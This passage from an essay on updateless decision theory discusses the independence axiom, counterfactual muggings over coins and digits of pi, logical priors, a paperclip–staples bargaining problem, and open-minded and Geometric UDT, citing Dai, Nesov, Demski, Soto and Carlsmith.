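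An updateless agent with Allais's preferences is an example of what he had in mind. It can plan to gamble in the second game, pay $1,000 to get that plan, and refuse to pay again when the dealer makes a second offer, because it is still comparing a 10 per cent chance of $5 million with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

This removes an argument for independence but isn't an argument against it. Paying Omega doesn't violate the axiom either. The axiom compares options that have the same outcome after heads, and here a policy of paying brings $10,000 after heads while refusing brings nothing. Refusing can therefore be better given tails alone while a policy of paying is better over the whole toss, even though this resembles the pattern the axiom forbids. An agent that pays Omega can rank policies by expected utility, as UDT does, or in some other way, such as by giving extra weight to bad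 results.

Dai argued in 2009 that the independence axiom fails for uncertainty about one's place in the world. In a comment on the post, he says that UDT grew partly out of asking what happens without the axiom. When he wrote up the theory, he still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, but called it a placeholder. As far as he knows, nobody has found a replacement.

One defence of independence starts from an agent that chooses whole policies. In a 2012 post, Fallenstein imagined a genie that surveys every possible lookup table of responses and picks the one its owner would most prefer. Fallenstein argues that if one of an experiment's two possible results would make a plan look better than it does now, and the other would make it look no worse, then the plan should already look better. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that the genie stands outside time, whereas a real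 agent makes one decision after another. That reply doesn't help an updateless agent, which chooses in much the same way as the genie. A better reply is that the argument assumes that how the plan would look after each result determines its overall value. Someone who cares about the spread of results, as the mother does, has no reason to accept that assumption.

In practice, dropping the axiom may matter less than it seems. Armstrong argued in 2009 that an agent facing many independent gambles of limited size, whose payoffs add up, should come to judge them by their averages even without the axiom, unless it is fond of risk. However, according to the post, his argument doesn't cover gambles that change wealth by a percentage, since each outcome then changes the stakes of the next.

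### Belief or concern

An agent can imitate conditioning by not caring about excluded worlds, as Fallenstein accepted. It could also care about them, but somewhat less than it cares about the actual world, which neither updateful nor updateless theories allow. Dai tests this idea with a mugging in which Omega asks for $100 after tails and would have given $101 after heads.

Under the prior, a policy of paying gains 50 cents on average, so a fully updateless agent pays. Now suppose the agent gives gains in an excluded world a weight k, where k = 1 counts them in full and k = 0 ignores them. The coin is fair, so the two probabilities cancel, and the agent pays if 101k is greater than 100, which requires k to be above about 0.99. In the original mugging, with $10,000 at stake, it pays if 10,000k is greater than 100, so k need only exceed 0.01.

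Being willing to pay in the original case is therefore weak evidence that someone is updateless. A person who values a dollar in the heads world at two cents will pay Omega $100 when the prize is $10,000, but will refuse when it is $101, or even $4,999. Refusing in the original case is more informative, because it means valuing that dollar at a cent or less.

We can't tell from the agent's choice whether a low weight comes from belief or from concern, because the choice depends only on probability multiplied by k. An agent that refuses Dai's offer may care slightly less about the heads world, or it may care fully but think that the coin had less than a 49.75 per cent chance of landing heads. Other bets can separate the two. Before the toss, neither result is excluded, so an ordinary bet on the coin shows what probability the agent gives to heads. Afterwards, even an agent that pays Omega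 has no doubt about the result, and will bet at any odds that the coin landed tails, provided that nobody's prediction of the bet affects anything else. It differs from an agent that refuses to pay in how much the heads world counts in its choice, and "concern" seems a better name for that than "belief".

The weight needn't be the same for everything the agent values. Dai suggests that its concern for others might be updateless while its concern for itself changes with what it observes. Such an agent might pay $100 of a charity's money for the $101 the charity would have received after heads, but refuse the same exchange with its own money. This fits the charity bet, where none of the ten people cared who the decider was, and it allows ordinary selfishness. But it doesn't settle how quickly self-concern should fade, or whether it should disappear.

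A single weight is also harder to apply to transparent boxes. Because the agent's policy affects what it sees in them, a discount on "the excluded world" may apply to different worlds under different policies.

For any weight k below one, the agent's plan conflicts with its later choice over some range of prizes. If k is 0.9, the agent wants before the toss to pay $100 whenever the prize after heads is above $100, but afterwards it refuses if that prize is below about $111. The agent in the Allais game has the same conflict over a wider range of prizes. Only k = 1 removes the conflict, which is a reason to favour it for anyone who thinks that agents should keep to their plans. Someone who thinks that only the actual world matters would expect the conflict to arise once the agent learns how the coin landed.

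Letting the agent choose its own weight doesn't settle what the weight should be, for the same reason that asking what a designer would build didn't. An agent with k = 0.9 would set k to 1 for tosses that Omega hasn't yet forecast, but leave it at 0.9 for a coin the agent has already seen land tails.

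## A digit of pi in place of a coin: which prior should count

An agent that refuses to pay Omega after tails can still admit that the coin might have landed heads. Nesov's September 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with a fact that could not have been different. Omega says it has calculated that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and it asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would pay when the digit is even.

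The agent's doubt about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty that calculation alone could settle. Someone who hasn't done the calculation can reasonably give odd and even a probability of one half each. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. But with the digit, the world in which Omega hands over $10,000 is mathematically impossible, and it seemed possible only to someone who hadn't done the calculation.

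Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth couldn't have been different. In one of his comparisons, Omega chooses the position of the digit at random. About half the positions hold an even digit, so this is much like tossing a coin. A reader pointed out that Omega might already know the 10,000th digit and use it to take people's money without risk. Nesov replied that Omega's decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, suggests asking the agent for a random number before explaining the game, as a safeguard. A random position makes the case less strange than a single fixed digit does, though, because there really are other positions at which the agent would have won.

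### Whether the predicted agent does the sum

In an exchange that led to Nesov's post, Dai argued that an agent able to calculate the digit should do so, and should refuse to pay if the digit is even. This policy seems to do well in both cases. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent, the simulated agent calculates the digit, finds that it is odd and pays, and Omega rewards the real agent. If the digit is even, the agent refuses and loses nothing.

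Nesov answered that Omega is asking what the agent would do if the digit were even, not what it does given the true digit. He imagined a program that pays only if the digit is odd, and a game about the 10,001st digit, which is 5. The program pays when run normally. But Omega replaces the result of the program's calculation with "even" and runs the altered version, which doesn't pay, so the real program gets nothing.

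Dai and Nesov describe different games. The table gives the average results, assuming odd and even are equally likely, for an agent that always pays and one that pays only if it concludes that the digit is odd.

| How Omega makes its forecast when the digit is odd | Always pays | Pays only if it concludes "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent, which calculates the true digit | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Tells a simulated agent "even", and it takes Omega's word | $4,950 | $0 |
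| Tells a simulated agent "even", but it checks and finds the digit is odd | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Changes the result of the simulated agent's calculation to "even" | $4,950 | $0 |

The selective payer comes out ahead whenever the simulated agent can discover the true digit, because it can then tell a test from a real request and never has to give up anything. The game resembles the original mugging only if the simulated agent believes that the digit is even.

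Dai later agreed that there is an objective answer to what an agent would do if told the digit was even, since Omega can run the agent's code on that input. He also argued that an agent should pay if Omega tampers with the calculation. An agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or its code has been altered, so it should act as though it doesn't know the digit. This is the argument that the agent might be a simulation, applied to a calculation instead of a coin. It gives the agent a reason to pay without supposing that pi could have been different, but it doesn't apply if the agent is sure that nobody has tampered with its code.

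### Changing one sum and leaving the rest

Dai doubted that the question of what the agent would do if the digit *were* even has an answer. He asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, or with zero. With zero, Omega would have to forecast what the agent would do if zero were odd. Dai thought the forecast would depend on arbitrary details of Omega's program. An agent that knew those details could rewrite itself to get the forecast it wanted, so no decision algorithm would leave itself unchanged across all such problems.

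Nesov replied that a digit of pi is easier to deal with than whether 1 is even, because almost everything the agent knows about the digit comes from one procedure. Omega can change that procedure's output and leave the rest of the agent alone. Whether 1 is even affects far more of what the agent knows, so changing it would be much harder, but Nesov thought the same idea would extend to it.

An example from the discussion shows why this is difficult: what is 13 × 3 if 3 × 3 is 8? A person who multiplies column by column might say 38. A machine that works in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so the supposition doesn't determine what it should change. Two agents that behave alike in every ordinary situation could get different forecasts just because they do arithmetic differently, which would violate the fairness assumption behind the proof about UDT1.1 and self-modification.

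If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses", because anything follows from a false premise. Another method, suggested in the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), is for Omega to go by the shorter proof. For a program that simply pays when asked, the proof that it pays takes a few lines, while the proof that it refuses has to include calculating a million digits.

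A commenter objected that the digit might have a very short proof of its own, and the agent would then lose money for a reason unrelated to its policy. The reply was that a mathematical fact can work as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have accepted a bet on whether 1 = 1. This seems right, but it makes the verdict depend on how hard the fact is to prove, which varies from one agent to another.

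Demski and Garrabrant show how badly an agent can choose when it reasons from false premises about itself. Their agent can take $5 or $10, and it searches for proofs of what it would get in each case. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, because it proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That statement is true in formal logic only because the agent won't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant list *logical updatelessness*, the extension of Dai's theory to uncertainty about mathematics, among the open problems in decision theory.

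### A program written before the sum

The 2012 post describes an AI that has to write a program that will face the mugging over the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't yet calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if Omega asks. Making the program pay if asked is like accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, so it will write a program that pays, even though the program may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

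This is the designer's argument from the coin version, and the same reply applies: a designer who knew the digit would build an AI that refuses. Nesov also raised an objection that doesn't apply to a coin. The AI can refer to the digit without knowing it, so it can tell the program to calculate the digit and act on the result. He thought an agent that sees tails learns which of several worlds it is in, and all of those worlds keep their value. An agent that calculates the digit learns that one of the worlds it had considered never existed, so in his view what would have happened there has no value.

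Another commenter pointed out that telling the program to calculate the digit makes no difference. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so "pay if asked" already means "pay if the digit is even". Nesov concluded that the program should refuse. The person who had proposed the argument at first thought Nesov had refuted it, then changed their mind.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an agent meant to satisfy both sides. It would pay in the mugging, but would still calculate the digit when that was useful. Suppose someone offers it an ordinary bet in which it wins $10 for naming the digit's parity correctly and loses $10 otherwise. It would win nothing on average by guessing, but $10 by calculating the digit first. An agent that held the probability at one half and chose its answer directly would miss out on the $10.

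The proposed agent chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an answer. It spreads its weight over several mathematical theories, such as ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even, and ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that it is odd. One of these is inconsistent, but finding the contradiction takes a long calculation. To judge a program, the agent uses these theories to sample valid proofs about what would follow from running it. Under either theory, a program that calculates the digit before betting wins $10. In the mugging, a program that pays loses $100 under one theory and gains $10,000 under the other, so the agent runs it.

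The agent therefore needs a *logical prior*, a set of weights over mathematical theories. The post suggests that it should inherit these weights from its creators, who couldn't do the calculations. That settles the case of the billionth digit if the creators didn't know it. But they did know that 2 + 2 = 4, and their ancestors may have known less. The post doesn't explain whose knowledge should determine the weights.

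### Paperclips and staples

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Dai considered two agents, one that wants only to make paperclips and one that wants only to make staples. Omega tells the paperclip maximiser that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and that the digit is odd. Omega has therefore made a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put the paperclip maximiser in charge. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put the staples maximiser in charge of a universe that could yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The paperclip maximiser checks the digit and confirms that it is odd.

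The staples maximiser then asks for control of the universe. It argues that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that whoever got control should hand it to the other. Under the prior, the paperclip maximiser expects ½ × 10²⁰ paperclips from that agreement and ½ × 10¹⁰ from keeping control. The agreement is ten billion times better for each side, but if the paperclip maximiser honours it now, it will make no paperclips.

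Nesov's first answer was that the paperclip maximiser should keep everything. On his account, agents in different situations can coordinate by setting aside whatever they don't all know, then choosing a plan for all of them. After a coin toss, the two agents' counterparts have seen different results, so they set the result aside. But both agents can calculate the digit of pi, so they may use it in their plan, which will then ignore the world in which the digit is even.

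Dai asked what would happen if Omega explained the rules before the agent could calculate the digit, and offered to let it replace itself with an agent that would hand over control. Refusing would mean giving up an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips for an even chance of 10¹⁰. If accepting is right, an agent that later keeps control is one its earlier self would have wanted to replace.

Nesov changed his mind several times in the thread and ended by saying he no longer knew the correct decision. He was troubled that learning the digit leaves the agents with a worse bargain whichever way it turns out. The agent in control keeps its small prize, and the agent without control has nothing to offer in exchange for the large prize. He suggested treating the problem as if it had four agents, the actual pair and an impossible pair who know they are impossible, and letting all four agree on a plan without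 using the digit. Dai replied that he was similarly confused.

Others in the discussions tried to show that cooperating brings a benefit in the real world. If Omega plays games like this on many planets, the roles will be reversed on about half of them. A paperclip maximiser that hands over control can then expect staples maximisers that reason the same way to hand control to its counterparts elsewhere, which will make real paperclips. This is a good reason to cooperate, but only if there are other games. Nesov objected that this argument solves a different problem, how to divide all the prizes at once, and that an agent does best in each game considered alone by taking the whole prize.

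Dai thought his problem avoided one difficulty of the mugging. A description of the mugging has to include how Omega forecasts behaviour under a false supposition about pi. The bargaining problem is well defined without such a forecast, although the paperclip maximiser still has to decide whether the staples maximiser would have handed over control in return. If it wouldn't have, the two decisions aren't linked and the paperclip maximiser has no reason to give anything up.

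He compared the problem to one faced by two people building an AI together, who must decide how much weight to give each person's goals. They can fix the weights now, before they know how efficiently the AI could serve each person's goals, or let the AI negotiate on their behalf once it has worked that out. If they wait, the AI may still have to decide whether to bargain as though it knew less than it does.

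### How far back to go

Dai also asked what agreement the paperclip maximiser would have made if it hadn't known that the *first* digit of pi was odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If it should honour every agreement it would have made in ignorance, there is no obvious limit to how much of its knowledge it should disregard.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has the same worry about any theory that tells agents to follow the policy they would have committed to from some earlier standpoint. He asks whether they should go back to childhood or to before birth, and whether a person not yet born would know the basic facts of logic. Such a person might assign some probability to being born into a world where 2 + 2 = 5. An agent's real earlier self isn't always a good guide either, since it may have been ignorant or held a religion the agent now rejects. And there may never have been a time when the agent knew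 the rules of Omega's game but not the digit, in which case the theory relies on a standpoint that nobody has occupied.

Carlsmith doesn't think giving up a guaranteed gain is a decisive objection to these theories, but he worries that nobody seems able to say what they recommend. For all anyone can show, an agent that cares about logically impossible worlds might have to spend its life building statues to please the average of all the impossible gods.

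In the mugging, a little uncertainty about the digit is enough to change the verdict. Let r be the probability of an odd digit from the chosen standpoint. Paying is better if 10,000r is greater than 100(1 − r), that is, if r is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. An agent should therefore pay if it judges from the moment when a rough calculation had left it 98 per cent sure of "even", but refuse if it judges from a moment when it was 99.9 per cent sure. In the bargaining problem, the paperclip maximiser should hand over control if the probability of an even digit from the chosen standpoint is more than about one in ten billion.

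People who disagree about paying in the coin case at least agree that the probability of heads was one half before the toss. There is no comparable moment for a digit of pi. The outcome that calculation rules out has a probability of one half for someone who hasn't calculated the digit and almost zero for someone who has, and both people can exist at the same time. With the digit, unlike the coin, the description of the problem therefore can't settle which standpoint to use.

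An agent with a fixed prior can also lose a lot of money. Demski (2024) begins *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* with a mugging that Omega repeats on a single toss. Suppose Omega asks for $100 a thousand times, each time offering $10,000 if the toss had gone the other way. Each payment looks worthwhile by the prior, so an updateless agent keeps paying and loses $100,000. It would have come out ahead over a thousand separate tosses, but here every request depends on the same result. Even if the prior was bad, the agent would not correct it after any of the thousand requests.

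### A driver Alice had not thought of

In the cases so far, the agent at the early standpoint has known too little about which possibility is real. The agent can also leave a possibility out altogether. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) examine this in *Open-minded updatelessness* using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going.

Alice is playing Chicken against a perfect predictor who moves first, and she sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if he swerves and she keeps going, −1 if he keeps going and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. He swerves if he predicts that she will keep going whatever he does, so her best policy is to always keep going. But then Alice sees him keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers might be crazy and never swerve.

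A *closed-minded* updateless agent stays with its original plan, so Alice crashes if she is one. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given all the possibilities it can now think of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. Let c be the probability that Alice now thinks she should have given to crazy drivers. The policy of never swerving is worth −10c, because she crashes only if the other driver is crazy. The policy of swerving when the other driver keeps going is worth −1, because a normal predictor would take advantage of it. Swerving is therefore better if c is above one tenth, so she swerves if she settles on one half.

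If Alice settles on 5 per cent, however, she keeps going and crashes, even though she can see the other car coming. An open-minded agent is still updateless, so Alice uses what she sees to add a possibility to her list, but not as evidence about which possibility is real. A conditioning agent would swerve as soon as it saw that the other driver wasn't going to.

Open-mindedness also lets a normal predictor exploit Alice. If he foresees that she will think of crazy drivers when he keeps going, and will then swerve, he can keep going on purpose. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer following that policy, on the grounds that closed-mindedness leads to worse results when the prior has left out something important.

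A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a commitment loses some of its value if there is any way to revoke it. The reply was that Alice gives up no expected value by the prior she now accepts. That is true, but the predictor responds to what she will do, not to which prior she accepts, so a commitment she might revise will sometimes deter him less.

She also needs a way to set her new prior. One popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, is to keep the relative odds of the old possibilities the same when adding a new one. It doesn't determine how probable the new possibility is, and critics argue that thinking of a new possibility can change the old odds too. For example, someone who learns about trick coins for the first time might reconsider the odds of heads against tails. Macé and colleagues don't choose a method for setting the new prior, and they leave logical uncertainty aside.

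### The standpoints compared

Demski's *Geometric UDT* divides the possible worlds into groups based on an agent's uncertainty about what it should care about. The theory requires a policy that is *Pareto-optimal* for those groups, meaning that no other policy would be better for one group without being worse for another.

The table applies the four proposals to Alice's game and to the version of the digit-of-pi problem in which Omega convinces the simulated agent that the digit is even.

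| Standpoint | Digit of pi | Alice's game |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first prior | Pay, if that prior left the digit open | Keep going |
| The moment it could first have committed itself | Pay only if it didn't yet know the digit | Keep going |
| A prior revised to include new possibilities | Probably pay | Swerve if c is above 10% |
| Geometric UDT, dividing worlds by the disputed fact | Either | Either |

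The first prior gives a definite answer only if it covers the case. An agent built with no concept of Omega has no policy for the mugging, and one built with a table of the digits of pi would refuse to pay. Whether an agent should pay then depends on what its makers happened to put in it.

If we use the prior the agent had when it could first have committed itself, we don't have to invent a standpoint that nobody has occupied. But in Nesov's version Omega announces the rules and the digit together, so the agent could not commit itself to this game before learning the digit, and under this rule it refuses the bargain. In Dai's variation Omega explains the rules first, and the agent agrees. It is hard to believe that the order of Omega's two statements should matter so much. The agent could have made an earlier, general commitment to do whatever it would have agreed to in ignorance, but it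 would then have to decide how much ignorance to assume. As Nesov remarked in the bargaining thread, someone who relies on early commitments may not be able to go back far enough, and has to plan for every detail in advance.

Open-minded updatelessness probably favours paying. Hearing about Omega's game adds a possibility the agent hadn't thought of, while learning that the digit is even doesn't, because the agent always knew it was either odd or even. However, the agent is supposed to adopt the prior it *now* thinks it should have had. If it now thinks a good prior would have been consistent with arithmetic, it will give no weight to the digit being odd and refuse to pay. The principle therefore needs a further rule about which discoveries may change the prior.

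Suppose the agent follows Geometric UDT and puts the worlds with an odd digit in one group and those with an even digit in another. Paying is worth $10,000 in the odd group and −$100 in the even one, while refusing is worth nothing in either. Each policy is better for one group and worse for the other, so both are Pareto-optimal. The same is true of keeping or handing over control in the bargaining problem, and of Alice's two policies when she separates normal drivers from crazy ones.

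This verdict is more cautious than ordinary UDT's, since it allows an agent to disregard impossible worlds but doesn't require it to. But several policies can satisfy the Pareto condition, so the agent needs a further rule for choosing among them. The agent also has to decide how to divide the worlds into groups, and Alice can't put worlds with crazy drivers in their own group before she has thought of such drivers.

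### When it is better not to know

Soto argues that there is a more basic difficulty than the choice of standpoint. An agent that expects to meet Omega has a reason not to learn the digit, because learning it could stop the agent from coordinating with its counterpart in the other world. The agent also has many ordinary reasons to learn the digit, since knowing more mathematics will help it with problems it can't foresee. The same conflict arises for every fact it might learn.

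Soto objects to the natural answer, which is that the agent should learn everything and then decide what to use. If this decision depends on what the agent has learned, Soto argues, the agent has already lost the advantage of not knowing. If it doesn't, the agent is being updateless, and the information makes no difference.

The conflict is worse when both parties are updateless. Suppose each driver in Chicken can commit to never swerving. Whoever commits first wins, because the other will see the commitment and give way. Thinking about what the other driver may do is dangerous, since a driver who concludes that the other has committed has a reason to swerve, so each has a motive to commit before thinking much. If both are confident enough that the other will give way, both commit and they crash. Choosing by the prior helped Alice when only she did it, but it doesn't ensure that two such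 agents will cooperate.

In a reply to a commenter, Soto concedes that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if it has a prior and wants the best expected result by that prior. But he thinks updateless agents probably do worse on average in complicated environments, because they can't correct a bad prior and are more likely to fail to coordinate. He also mentions unpublished work by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, in which updateless policies aren't very hard to compute and do well in the long run. Those results assume that there is little information an agent would be better off not learning, which is the point in dispute.

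Another reply, which Soto attributes to Yudkowsky, is that superintelligent agents would surely be clever enough to avoid such crashes. Soto accepts that it is usually sensible to expect them to solve problems that look impossible to people. But the agents they deal with would be just as clever, so predicting one another would become harder as they improved. He thinks they might learn that some kinds of information are safe to have, though they would have to learn this before a hasty commitment made it useless.

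Soto regards open-minded updatelessness as a way to choose partial commitments that look good to us now, not as a way to escape the conflict, though he notes that others disagree. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the aim more hopefully, as combining the advantages of updating and not updating by letting some probabilities change. The agent from the 2013 workshop, which decides what to calculate before calculating it, is another attempt to combine these advantages. It can calculate the digit for an ordinary bet and ignore it for Omega, but only if its logical prior already covers both kinds of offer and gives them sensible weights.
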